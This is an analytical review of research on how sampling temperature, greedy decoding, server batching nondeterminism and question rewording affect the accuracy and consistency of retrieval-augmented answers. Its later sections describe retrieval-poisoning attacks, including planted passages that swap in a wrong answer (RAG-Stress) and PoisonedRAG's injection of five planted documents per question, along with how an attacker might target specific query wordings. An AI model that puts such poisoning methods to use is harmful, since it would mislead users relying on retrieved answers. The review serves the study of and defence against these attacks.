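HotpotQA's reference answers are often only a word or two long, so the researchers first used GPT-4o to expand each into a sentence. They then scored every answer with BERTScore, which uses vectors from a language model to match each token to the most similar token in the reference. This gives credit for paraphrases. They measured spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For example, three runs that score 0.96, 0.95 and 0.91 have a coefficient of about 0.03.

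### Where the scores fall

The GPT models scored 0.95 to 0.97 below T = 1.4, and from that point their scores fell steeply. The Llama models scored 0.92 to 0.93 and began to decline at T = 0.6, but more gently, so by T = 2.0 they scored higher than the GPT models. The DeepSeek model stayed at about 0.90 throughout. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum temperature of 1.4 for GPT models and 0.6 for Llama models. They left most other settings at their defaults. If those defaults cut off unlikely tokens for one family but not the other, that could partly explain why the GPT scores fell more steeply.

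The kind of damage mattered most at high temperatures. At T = 2.0, GPT-4o's scores fell only slightly when names in the evidence were masked, but considerably more when sentences were replaced or missing. The spread between runs followed a similar pattern to the averages. In the GPT models, the spread grew markedly from T = 1.4. Temperature affected the spread more than the kind of damage did in most models, but Llama 3.2 1B's spread didn't change noticeably under any condition. Intact evidence gave the most consistent scores in every model on bridge questions, but not always on comparison questions.

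These scores are hard to translate into right and wrong answers. At T = 2.0, GPT-4o's answers often scored between 0.70 and 0.80, and some of its output at that temperature was code fragments, random tokens and mixed languages. If gibberish can score above 0.7, a drop of a few hundredths may be serious. BERTScore can also miss serious errors. One question asks whether Indiana University or Ohio State University has the third-largest campus in the United States. Two full-sentence answers that differ only in the university's name would get similar scores, although one is wrong.

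### Does temperature amplify the damage?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature does more harm when the evidence is damaged, because GPT-4o's scores then fell further than they did with intact evidence. This would be a positive interaction between temperature and damage, but they show the results as curves and do not estimate the interaction or test whether it is larger than expected by chance. They also give one temperature threshold per model family, with none specific to intact evidence, so much of the loss probably occurs with intact evidence too.

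The softmax formula shows why a model might break down suddenly at high temperatures whatever the documents contain. Suppose the right token scores 20 points more than each of 100,000 unsuitable tokens. This is the combined probability of the unsuitable tokens, and the chance that an answer of 20 tokens contains at least one of them:

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at each step | Chance of at least one in 20 tokens |
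|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.2 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 1.4 | 6% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 82% | almost 100% |

The numbers in this example are invented, but a real vocabulary is about this large, and one would expect a sharp drop somewhere above T = 1. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would remove all the unsuitable tokens here at T = 1.4, but not at T = 2.0.

Garbling that affected all answers equally would shrink the score gap between intact and damaged evidence. Suppose answers score 0.96 with intact evidence and 0.93 with damaged evidence, and at T = 2.0 half of the answers in each condition turn into gibberish that scores 0.75. The averages become 0.855 and 0.84, so the gap falls from 0.03 to 0.015. If the gap widened for GPT-4o, as Zhou and colleagues report, garbling must have been more common or more severe when the evidence was damaged.

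A possible reason is answer length. When a sentence was missing or replaced, the models often explained that the document did not contain the information. GPT-4o's reply of this kind to the campus question at T = 0.6 used about 50 words, whereas a direct answer would need about ten. A longer answer gives sampling more chances to introduce an error. This would also explain why masked names did less harm at T = 2.0, since the models tended to respond to them with incomplete or wrong answers instead of long refusals. Zhou and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess. If it is right, temperature amplifies damage in their experiment mainly because damaged documents lead to longer answers.

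We can't tell from the garbled examples how common the problem was, because the researchers chose the question in each condition with the largest difference between intact and damaged evidence.

### A temperature setting with no effect

The DeepSeek model's curve may be flat because the temperature setting had no effect, which is a simpler explanation than robustness. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the deepseek-reasoner interface does not support temperature or top-p. To stay compatible with existing software, it accepts requests that set them but ignores the values. Zhou and colleagues link to this documentation in a footnote but don't mention this limitation.

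Assuming they used DeepSeek's own interface, as the model name implies, changing the temperature had no effect, so the flat curve across their 11 temperatures is not evidence about temperature. They recommend deepseek-reasoner for applications that need steady performance across temperatures, but its performance would then be steady only because the model ignores the setting.

The DeepSeek results provide an accidental check on noise, with 33 runs per question for each version of the evidence. Zhou and colleagues report that damage to the evidence began to affect the spread of scores on bridge questions at T = 0.2, and that scores were slightly more variable at T = 2.0 than at T = 0.6. If the temperature setting had no effect, it caused neither pattern, and patterns of that size in the other models' curves may also be noise. DeepSeek's lower score of 0.90 may not mean lower accuracy, because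 the model sometimes replied with a single word, such as "Brewery", which would match a full reference sentence poorly even if it were right.

DeepSeek's documentation page *Thinking Mode* states that the interface also ignores temperature for the newer V4 models (2026) when they reason before answering, which they do by default. Anyone repeating the experiment on V4 would have to switch off reasoning first.

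### Between 0 and 1

Most systems run at temperatures between 0 and 1. In this range, Zhou and colleagues found no decline in the GPT models and only the start of a gradual decline in the Llama models. They also cite a 2024 study by Matthew Renze, which found that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that temperature affects correctness more than the kind of damage does therefore rests largely on temperatures above 1, which few developers would use.

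Small effects might still not have shown up in BERTScore. In their medical comparison, Presacan and colleagues measured how much each metric varied across 11 decoding methods. The average coefficient of variation was about 0.002 for BERTScore and 0.029 for ROUGE, so ROUGE varied nearly 15 times as much relative to its mean. A BERTScore curve could therefore look flat even if changing the decoding method noticeably altered the wording.

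The medical comparison used no retrieved documents, so it also provides a useful baseline for the effect of decoding. Beam search had the best average rank, followed by contrastive search, which penalises repetition, and diverse beam search, which penalises overlap between the candidate answers. The worst were top-p sampling, top-k sampling and eta sampling, which drops tokens below a probability threshold that depends on the model's uncertainty. After correction for multiple comparisons, five pairs of methods differed significantly, each consisting of a form of beam search and one of those three sampling methods. None of the pairs included greedy decoding, so the overall advantage of deterministic methods is weak evidence for greedy decoding in particular.

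For the best model on each task, greedy decoding and temperature sampling scored within 0.01 of each other on translation, summarisation and image captioning. Greedy decoding led by 0.022 on question answering. Sampling led by 0.018 on dialogue, which was scored with MAUVE, a metric that compares the overall distributions of generated and human text. Presacan and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9 and kept the best, which gave sampling a small advantage because greedy decoding has no setting to tune.

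Answers can vary more in meaning as temperature rises from 0 to 1 without becoming less accurate. *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a student paper, describes a test with nine questions from a machine-learning textbook, each paired with a fixed, intact passage. A model answered each question 30 times at each of five temperatures in this range. The answers grew more dispersed in meaning as the temperature rose, earliest and most strongly on the hard questions. Yet the average correctness score over all 1,350 answers, as judged by a language model, was 0.996 out of 1, a total shortfall equal to between five and six completely wrong answers. With so few errors, the test was unlikely to reveal a change in accuracy, and nine questions are too few to generalise from.

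*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) contains the most precise test in this range, although its documents were unfamiliar rather than damaged. The researchers took the introductions of 100 documents on well-known topics, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing names, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the structure and arithmetic consistent. The model had to answer in one line from the document alone, or reply "Cannot be determined" if the document didn't contain the answer.

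Their main experiment used greedy decoding, and all nine models were less accurate on the fictitious documents. To check whether this depended on decoding, they repeated the test with two models at T = 0.5 and T = 1.0, averaging three runs at each:

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy, factual | Accuracy, fictitious | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0 | 69.67% | 66.48% | 3.19 |
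| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 0.5 | 69.42% | 66.02% | 3.40 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | 1.0 | 68.81% | 65.33% | 3.48 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0 | 91.67% | 88.78% | 2.88 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 91.61% | 88.69% | 2.92 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.0 | 91.00% | 88.06% | 2.94 |

The gap changed by at most 0.29 points between temperatures, and all four confidence intervals for this change included zero. Zhou and colleagues did not estimate this interaction. Temperature itself also had little effect, as going from greedy decoding to T = 1.0 lowered accuracy by 0.67 to 1.15 points, depending on the model and the documents.

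Tighidet and colleagues caution that the gap may vary with temperature and decoding method. The one-line format probably also helped keep the differences small, because a short answer has few points where sampling can change it.

### Slanted articles about COVID-19 treatments

Unlike damaged sentences, many real documents are written to support a position. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), Salari, Amamou and colleagues tested whether temperature affects how much of a document's slant ends up in the answer. They collected 1,107 scientific articles on COVID-19 from 2020 to 2022, of which 116 promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. They identified three dimensions of discourse, each with two poles, by analysing which words tended to occur together. They wrote six questions for each pole,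 and the system searched only that pole's articles.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5 answered at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, with and without documents. A regular prompt simply asked for an answer. An enhanced prompt described the pole's outlook and vocabulary and told the model to reflect them. The researchers then measured the similarity between the answers and reference texts from the same pole. In the version based on meaning, they compared vectors that represent the texts, with 1 as the highest possible score. Averaged over the four models and six poles, their published scores come to:

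| Condition | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, enhanced prompt | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| Documents, regular prompt | 0.816 | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| No documents, enhanced prompt | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| No documents, regular prompt | 0.770 | 0.813 | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.772 |

Salari and colleagues write in their abstract that similarity is highest at moderate temperatures and that overly deterministic sampling suppresses the transfer of discourse. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion section, where they write that similarity stays comparatively stable across temperatures when the system has documents.

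Both statements refer to the same very small rise. With documents and the enhanced prompt, similarity goes up by 0.009 between T = 0.1 and T = 0.5, then barely changes. The effect of temperature is statistically significant (p = 0.0002) because the four models shift fairly consistently, but adding the documents raises similarity by about 0.1 under the same prompt, more than ten times as much. The peak at T = 0.5 is only 0.001 above the value at T = 0.9, and with the regular prompt the highest value is at T = 0.9. The conclusion therefore describes the result better. The study didn't include greedy decoding, although T = 0.1 should be close to it.

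Even the small rise under the regular prompt comes almost entirely from Qwen, whose average goes from 0.830 at T = 0.1 to 0.862 at T = 0.3. The average of the other three models is 0.812 at T = 0.1 and 0.813 at T = 0.9.

Salari and colleagues also conclude that models without documents are more sensitive to temperature. This conclusion depends on the value of 0.813 at T = 0.3 in the bottom row, which looks like an error. At that temperature, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen score nearly the same without documents as with them, while at every other temperature they score much lower without documents. Perhaps some runs with documents were mislabeled. Without that value, the bottom row varies less with temperature than either of the rows with documents.

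Similarity to a set of articles is also a poor measure of slant. The articles at one pole promote hydroxychloroquine, but those at the opposite pole of the same dimension report research on mental health in the pandemic, which is a different subject rather than an opposing view. An answer about anxiety will resemble articles about anxiety whatever its outlook, and an answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine shares much of its vocabulary with one that recommends it. Answers with documents and the enhanced prompt also grew from 260 to 269 tokens as the temperature rose, which might have raised their similarity slightly. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may be needed to confirm the findings.

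### Damaged text and planted text

None of these experiments used documents written to produce a particular wrong answer. In the fictitious documents of Tighidet and colleagues, the right answer is whatever the document implies, so a model does well by trusting it, whereas trusting a planted document leads to the wrong answer. The study's partly fictitious documents are closer to misleading evidence because they mix real names with invented facts that may contradict the model's parametric knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of questions correctly with the factual documents, 91.88% when 80% of the names and numbers were invented, and 92.30% when all of them were. But the researchers varied the temperature only for fully factual and fully fictitious documents.

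Damaged sentences, such as those Zhou and colleagues used, don't support any particular wrong answer. Suppose the damage leaves the right answer with a probability of 0.4 and a refusal with 0.3, while many different wrong answers share the remaining 0.3. If each answer starts with its own token, greedy decoding is right on every run, and sampling at T = 1 is right on 40% of runs. If a planted page also left the right answer at 0.4 but gave the remaining 0.6 to the planted answer, greedy decoding would be wrong on every run.

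## Repeated runs and reworded questions: how often the answer stays the same

Greedy decoding can give different answers on repeated runs because, on most servers, the model's probabilities shift slightly even when the question, documents and settings are identical. These shifts can change the answer when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't always repeat itself

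A language model calculates its scores by adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is about this coarse. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that BF16 stores 1.00012 as exactly 1.

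A graphics processor (GPU) divides these sums among many cores. Yuan and colleagues say that the order of addition depends on how the GPU schedules its parallel threads. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, quotes and disputes this explanation. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets exactly the same result each time, and text generation rarely uses operations whose order depends on which core finishes first.

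According to the post, the main cause is batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and its GPU routines divide up each sum differently depending on the batch size. A large batch gives every core whole sums to compute, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the routine splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end, which changes the order of addition. *Detent* (2026) describes similar effects in other parts of a server, including how several GPUs combine their results.

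The same set of requests would still produce the same outputs. But users can't control what other requests the server is handling, so at temperature 0 the answer to a question can depend on how busy the server is. Yuan and colleagues' measurements fit this account, since their outputs changed when they altered the batch size, the number of GPUs or the type of GPU.

They also show how a small numerical change leads to a different answer. In one run, the most probable next token was "know" at 49.75%, ahead of "have" at 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" was narrowly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding picked a different word and the two texts diverged from there. With shifts of this size, greedy decoding could choose a planted answer with a probability of 52% when the server is quiet but not when it is busy.

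Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1.71 points for a model of the same size that doesn't write long reasoning. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, the figures were 1.04 and 0.83 points. Much of the spread on AIME is therefore probably due to the small number of questions.

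Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this problem because a seed has no effect on rounding errors in the probabilities (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

### What repeatable answers cost

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the GPU routines add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. With the new routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built this approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

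Making answers repeatable slows the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%.

Newer methods keep the fast routines and instead make every batch the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this by padding batches. In tests reported in *BlockLock* (2026), routines that work the same way at every batch size more than doubled the response time, while fixing the batch shape added only 5.4% to 6.9%. This increase is small enough that an operator could reasonably keep the batch shape fixed all the time.

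Getting the same answer on different types of GPU is harder. Yuan and colleagues recommend calculating in 32-bit precision, which cut the standard deviation of accuracy to 0.37 points or less on three of their benchmarks. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that this is slow, because the GPU has to read a 32-bit copy of the model's weights, and that differences become rare but can still occur.

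None of these fixes is meant to make answers more accurate, so a perfectly repeatable system may still give the planted answer every time.

### How often repeated runs disagree

The final answer changes much less often than the text. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 902 school mathematics questions from GSM8K, each in several wordings, for a total of 6,596 prompts. They ran each prompt twice with greedy decoding on Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4.1 mini, and Qwen3 8B with and without extended reasoning. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changes in the two directions were about equally common, as expected from noise, and average accuracy didn't shift systematically.

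Qwen3's answer changed on 1.7% of prompts with extended reasoning and 2.2% without it, so generating more text doesn't always make the final answer less stable. The test used no retrieved documents and can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another. The questions were also easy for most models in the study, with a median accuracy of about 94%. Answers could change more often on questions where misleading documents leave no answer clearly most likely.

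In some retrieval systems, the model writes the search query, which adds another source of variation. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compared three ways of answering questions about US company filings. In vector RAG, the system retrieves the eight passages closest to the question, as in the standard design. In text-to-SQL, the model writes a database query and answers from the result. In GraphRAG, the model writes a query that identifies the relevant companies in a graph of companies and people, and the system fetches text from those companies' filings.

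Amin asked 20 questions three times under each of three designs, always with the same DeepSeek model at temperature 0, and gave each attempt a label such as "pass", "refused" or "falsehood". The label varied across the three attempts in 9 of the 60 combinations of question and design, with seven in text-to-SQL, two in GraphRAG and none in vector RAG.

A likely reason is that the model writes a query in the two designs other than vector RAG, and a small change in that query can change the evidence the model receives next. Text-to-SQL was inconsistent on four of the five questions that required linking a person to several companies, and all six of the study's confident falsehoods came from text-to-SQL on questions of this type. A single test of such a question might have produced an honest refusal, while another run would have produced a false statement.

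Vector RAG's perfect consistency is less impressive given that the system refused to answer in 39 of its 60 attempts and passed only 9. The labels also don't show any differences between two answers in the same category.

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found high agreement between repeated runs even with a little sampling. Two small models, run locally, answered 1,273 medical exam questions three times each at T = 0.1, with and without retrieved passages. The general model's average agreement between runs was 0.997 without passages and 0.999 with them. The model trained on medical text averaged 0.992 in both conditions. Some of its extra disagreement may come from formatting, since about 0.4% of its replies didn't follow the required answer format, while all of the general model's did.

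The models had to choose one of four letters, so the wording of their answers couldn't vary much. Their accuracy was only 46% to 53%, so getting the same answer three times was poor evidence that it was correct.

### Varied wording and varied content

Longer answers can vary a lot without changing their conclusion. In *Temperature-Induced Uncertainty in Fixed-Context Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the Old Dominion University student paper mentioned earlier, answers to nine textbook questions varied more as the temperature rose but stayed almost entirely correct. To measure this variation, the researchers converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and reduced the vectors to points in two dimensions. They measured the typical distance between answers and the area of the smallest convex shape enclosing them.

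The language model that judged correctness also scored how well the passage supported each answer, and the average was 0.998 out of 1. Most of the spread must therefore have come from differences in wording or in which correct details the answers mentioned.

Each passage was intact, so little in it pointed away from the right answer. If a prompt about burns contained one page recommending ice and one warning against it, the same amount of spread could include both "yes" and "no". The vector measures might not distinguish that case from harmless rewording, because two answers that differ mainly in a "not" can have similar vectors. Measuring agreement on the extracted answer, as Atil and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

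### Rewording the question

Faghih and colleagues compared the effect of rewording a question with that of sampling again. They gave four models questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, and drew five answers to each wording at T = 0.7. They then measured how often one of two answers to a question was right and the other wrong. Such a split was more likely between answers to different wordings than between answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it occurred 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings.

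Repeating one prompt makes a system look more reliable than it is. The chance that all five attempts were right was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when the attempts used five different wordings than when they repeated one. Under greedy decoding, answers differed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases when the wording stayed the same and in up to 16.4% when it changed.

These experiments used no retrieval. In a RAG system, rewording can also change which documents the model receives. Researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland separated the two effects in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). They generated five paraphrases of each question and used greedy decoding to answer them, first with the five documents each paraphrase retrieved, then with the same documents for every paraphrase. A second language model judged how far the answers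 conveyed the same information.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B's answers to paraphrased questions scored 53.2% for agreement when each paraphrase had its own documents. Giving every paraphrase the same documents raised the score to 68.2%, but a lot of disagreement remained even without sampling.

Document overlap here is the number of documents two searches share, divided by the number of distinct documents they return together. If two searches return five documents each and have three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 43%. Agreement was 41.5% when overlap was below 20% and 64.9% when it was above 50%. With fixed documents, agreement was between 67% and 69% for both groups of questions, so differences in the documents explain most of this gap.

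An attacker could exploit this. If a planted page ranks in the top five for "Should I put ice on a burn?" but not for "What's the best first aid for a burn?", the attack may have no chance of working on a user who asks the second question, whatever the decoding method.

### Training a model to agree across wordings

The same researchers developed Con-RAG, a training method that rewards a model for giving similar answers to different wordings of a question. For each question they generated six paraphrases, retrieved documents for each, and sampled four answers per paraphrase at T = 1. The reward for an answer is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases. With n paraphrases and g answers to each, the reward for answer j to paraphrase i is:

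r(i, j) = 1 / ((n − 1) × g) × Σ sim(answer(i, j), answer(u, m))

The sum covers every answer m to every other paraphrase u. With six paraphrases and four answers to each, there are 20 comparisons per answer, so the researchers used a random sample of three to save time. They measured similarity by word overlap. Training then makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average for its paraphrase, and less likely if it is below.

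For questions with short factual answers, they added a reward for accuracy. For longer answers, including those on Natural Questions, they rewarded only similarity. Here they also added a small penalty for drifting from the original model, because otherwise the model might learn to give the same vague reply to everything.

After training, they tested several decoding methods on Natural Questions. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the untrained system for comparison:

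| System and decoding | Judged accuracy | Agreement in wording | Agreement in content | Agreement in content, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, greedy | 61.0% | 14.2% | 53.2% | 68.2% |
| Con-RAG, greedy | 59.0% | 22.8% | 59.3% | 75.5% |
| Con-RAG, T = 0.5 | 60.0% | 20.2% | 58.1% | 74.0% |
| Con-RAG, top-p 0.9 | 58.0% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 72.3% |
| Con-RAG, top-k 50 | 57.0% | 17.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% |

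Under greedy decoding, training raised agreement in content by 6.1 points, or by 7.3 points with the same documents. Switching the trained model to top-k sampling lowered agreement by 3.8 and 3.7 points respectively, which is at least half of the gain. Sampling at T = 0.5 lowered it by only 1.2 and 1.5 points. Retrieving 15 documents instead of five lowered agreement by 3.2 points under greedy decoding, so decoding is one of several ordinary settings with an effect of about this size.

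Con-RAG keeps its advantage under every decoding method, according to the paper, but this compares sampled answers from the trained model with greedy answers from the untrained one. The researchers did not test plain RAG with sampling on these questions, so the table can't show whether training makes a model more or less sensitive to the decoding method.

The differences in accuracy are too small to interpret. The accuracy figures in the table are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of about 100 questions. A test of that size would have a standard error of about five points, and the paper gives no error bars.

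Training for agreement might also backfire when the evidence is misleading. The researchers acknowledge that their method can produce consistent but wrong answers, and argue that these are better than inconsistent wrong ones. They suggest that the method improves accuracy because correct content tends to recur across different retrieved documents, while invented content doesn't. A planted page that ranks highly for every paraphrase would also recur, so a reward based only on similarity could favour the planted answer, though they did not test this.

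### When sampling beats greedy decoding on consistency

The researchers also varied the temperature of a plain RAG system that used a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B. The questions came from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations:

| Temperature | Judged accuracy | Agreement in wording | Agreement in content | Agreement in content, same documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.0% | 6.6% | 35.3% | 62.3% |
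| 0.5 | 52.0% | 10.4% | 37.7% | 65.3% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 2.5% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The collapse at T = 2.0 matches the garbled text that other researchers found at that temperature. Surprisingly, answers at T = 0.5 agreed slightly more than greedy answers did.

This is possible because greedy decoding maximises agreement between runs of the same prompt, not between different prompts. Suppose one wording gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%, and another wording reverses these figures. Greedy decoding always picks "Yes" for the first and "No" for the second, so the answers never match. Sampling at T = 0.5 picks "Yes" 60% of the time for the first and 40% for the second, so the answers match 48% of the time. If both wordings favoured "Yes" by 55% to 45%, greedy answers would always match, but sampled answers would match only 52% of the time. Sampling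 can therefore give more matching answers overall only if rewording often reverses which answer is more likely.

Another possible explanation is that small models using greedy decoding sometimes get stuck repeating phrases in long answers. A little randomness can stop the repetition, which might also account for the rise in accuracy from 38% to 52%.

A third possibility is chance. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent accuracy figures near 45% is about seven points, so a 14-point rise is borderline evidence of an effect. The differences in content agreement are only 2.4 and 3.0 points. On Natural Questions, T = 0.5 lowered agreement on every measure.

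Con-RAG training raised this small model's accuracy on ELI5 from 38% to 58% under greedy decoding. If the rise in accuracy at temperature 0.5 is real, changing the untrained model to that temperature would have achieved 14 of those 20 points without training. It would also have achieved about a third of the gain in content agreement.

### Repeated runs with a false statement in the evidence

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on documents with a planted wrong answer, which none of the experiments above did. (This is a different team from the Zhou and colleagues who varied temperature with damaged evidence.) They took a passage that supported the right answer and edited the statement containing that answer, so that the passage supported a wrong answer of the same type. In one example, they changed the name of the video game series Tomb Raider to Uncharted. They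 left the rest of the evidence unchanged.

They measured the misleading rate, which is how often the edited passage made a model switch to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. They tested a strict instruction to treat the documents as the primary source even if they appeared mistaken, and a soft one to prefer the model's own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

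The main experiment used greedy decoding with a limit that kept answers short. For six systems, the researchers also tried sampling at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9 with five seeds, as well as greedy decoding with a limit of 256 tokens. These are the misleading rates on questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, under the strict instruction. Each is an average over three positions of the false statement in the passage:

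| System | Greedy, short answers | Sampling, five seeds | Greedy, up to 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 21.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 37.0% | 33.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 41.3% | 36.8% |
| REDSearcher | 44.0% | 45.9% | 42.7% |
| Search-R1 | 49.6% | 51.2% | 48.1% |

All six systems gave the planted answer more often with sampling than with either form of greedy decoding. This might be a small effect of sampling. The rounding described earlier would produce this difference if the planted answer's probability was below one half on most questions.

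However, Zhou, Chen and colleagues warn that the sampling runs and the 256-token greedy runs are not a matched comparison, because they may differ in more than the decoding rule. The length limit could matter because their scoring doesn't count a reply as misled if it contains both the right answer and the planted one. With 256 tokens, a model has room to write that the document names Uncharted but the right answer is Tomb Raider, so longer answers could lower the misleading rate even if greedy decoding had no effect. The two greedy columns differ by 0.1 to 1.7 points.

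DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result may not reflect sampling, because DeepSeek's own interface ignores the temperature setting when V4 models reason before answering, which they do by default.

The six systems ranked in the same order in the sampling runs and the 256-token greedy runs. This is not a demanding test, because even the closest two systems were 2.7 points apart under sampling. Changing the instruction had a larger effect than changing the decoding profile. Moving from the soft to the strict instruction raised the misleading rate by 8.7 to 14.3 points in the sampling runs and by 8.5 to 13.2 points in the 256-token greedy runs.

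Across the five seeds, the standard deviation of a system's misleading rate was at most 1.6 points. The rate was stable, but individual answers may not have been. If a test collected 1,000 independent answers, each with a 40% chance of being the planted one, the misleading rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between seeds. Yet two runs of the same question would match on whether they gave the planted answer just 52% of the time.

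## Decoding checks inside attack studies

Most direct evidence on how decoding affects a model's response to planted documents comes from side checks in papers about something else, like the sampling runs in *RAG-Stress*. Researchers who have built an attack or a defence repeat part of the experiment at another temperature to check whether their result depends on that setting.

A decoding check can show that an attack or defence works at different temperatures without precisely measuring the effect of decoding. An attack that succeeds on about 90% of questions at both a low and a high temperature is clearly robust to the change, as is a defence that halves the attack success rate (ASR) at both, but greedy and sampled decoding could still differ by several points. These checks also tend to use one or two models and report only averages, and their "low" temperature is sometimes 0.1 instead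 of greedy decoding.

### An attack that almost always works

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) described what became a standard attack on retrieval systems. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2025, and defence researchers still commonly use its method to produce test documents. The models it tested all date from 2023, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions and added five planted documents for each to a collection of 2.7 million texts. The system retrieved five texts per question, and on average 96% of them were planted, so the model saw almost no legitimate evidence. The default temperature was 0.1, and the researchers repeated the test at 1.0. These are the success rates for the black-box version of the attack, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever:

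| Model | T = 0.1 | T = 1.0 | T = 0.1, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 92% | 86% |

The average is 94.2% at T = 0.1 and 94.8% at T = 1.0. Zou and colleagues conclude that randomness in decoding does not affect the attack. The largest change is Vicuna's rise of four points, which has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +12 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The scoring method had at least as large an effect. The first two columns count any answer that contains the planted text. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fell by five points.

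Zou and colleagues also tested both temperatures on two other question sets and with a white-box attacker, who knows the retriever's parameters, for a total of 30 comparisons across the five models. The attack's success rate was lower at T = 1.0 in 19 comparisons, higher in five and the same in six, and the average fell from 94.5% to 93.6%. The rounding described earlier would produce a small fall like this when the attack is strong. But the comparisons reuse the same questions and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 30 separate experiments.

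### Why a high success rate can hide an effect

A success rate of 97% can rise by at most three points. It could fall much further, but only if the planted answer was not overwhelmingly likely on many questions. In the two-answer model, raising the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 1.0 lowers the planted answer's share by only one point if its probability at T = 1.0 is 0.99. If that probability is 0.6, the share falls by 38 points, from 98% to 60%. If it is 0.4, the share rises by 38 points, from 2% to 40%.

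An attack's average success rate under sampling at T = 1 limits what its success rate under greedy decoding can be. Greedy decoding can avoid the planted answer only if that answer's probability is one half or less. With 100 questions, each such question lowers the sampled average by at least half a point, so an average of 95% allows at most ten of them. The greedy success rate would therefore be between 90% and 100%. If the sampled rate were 50%, the greedy rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

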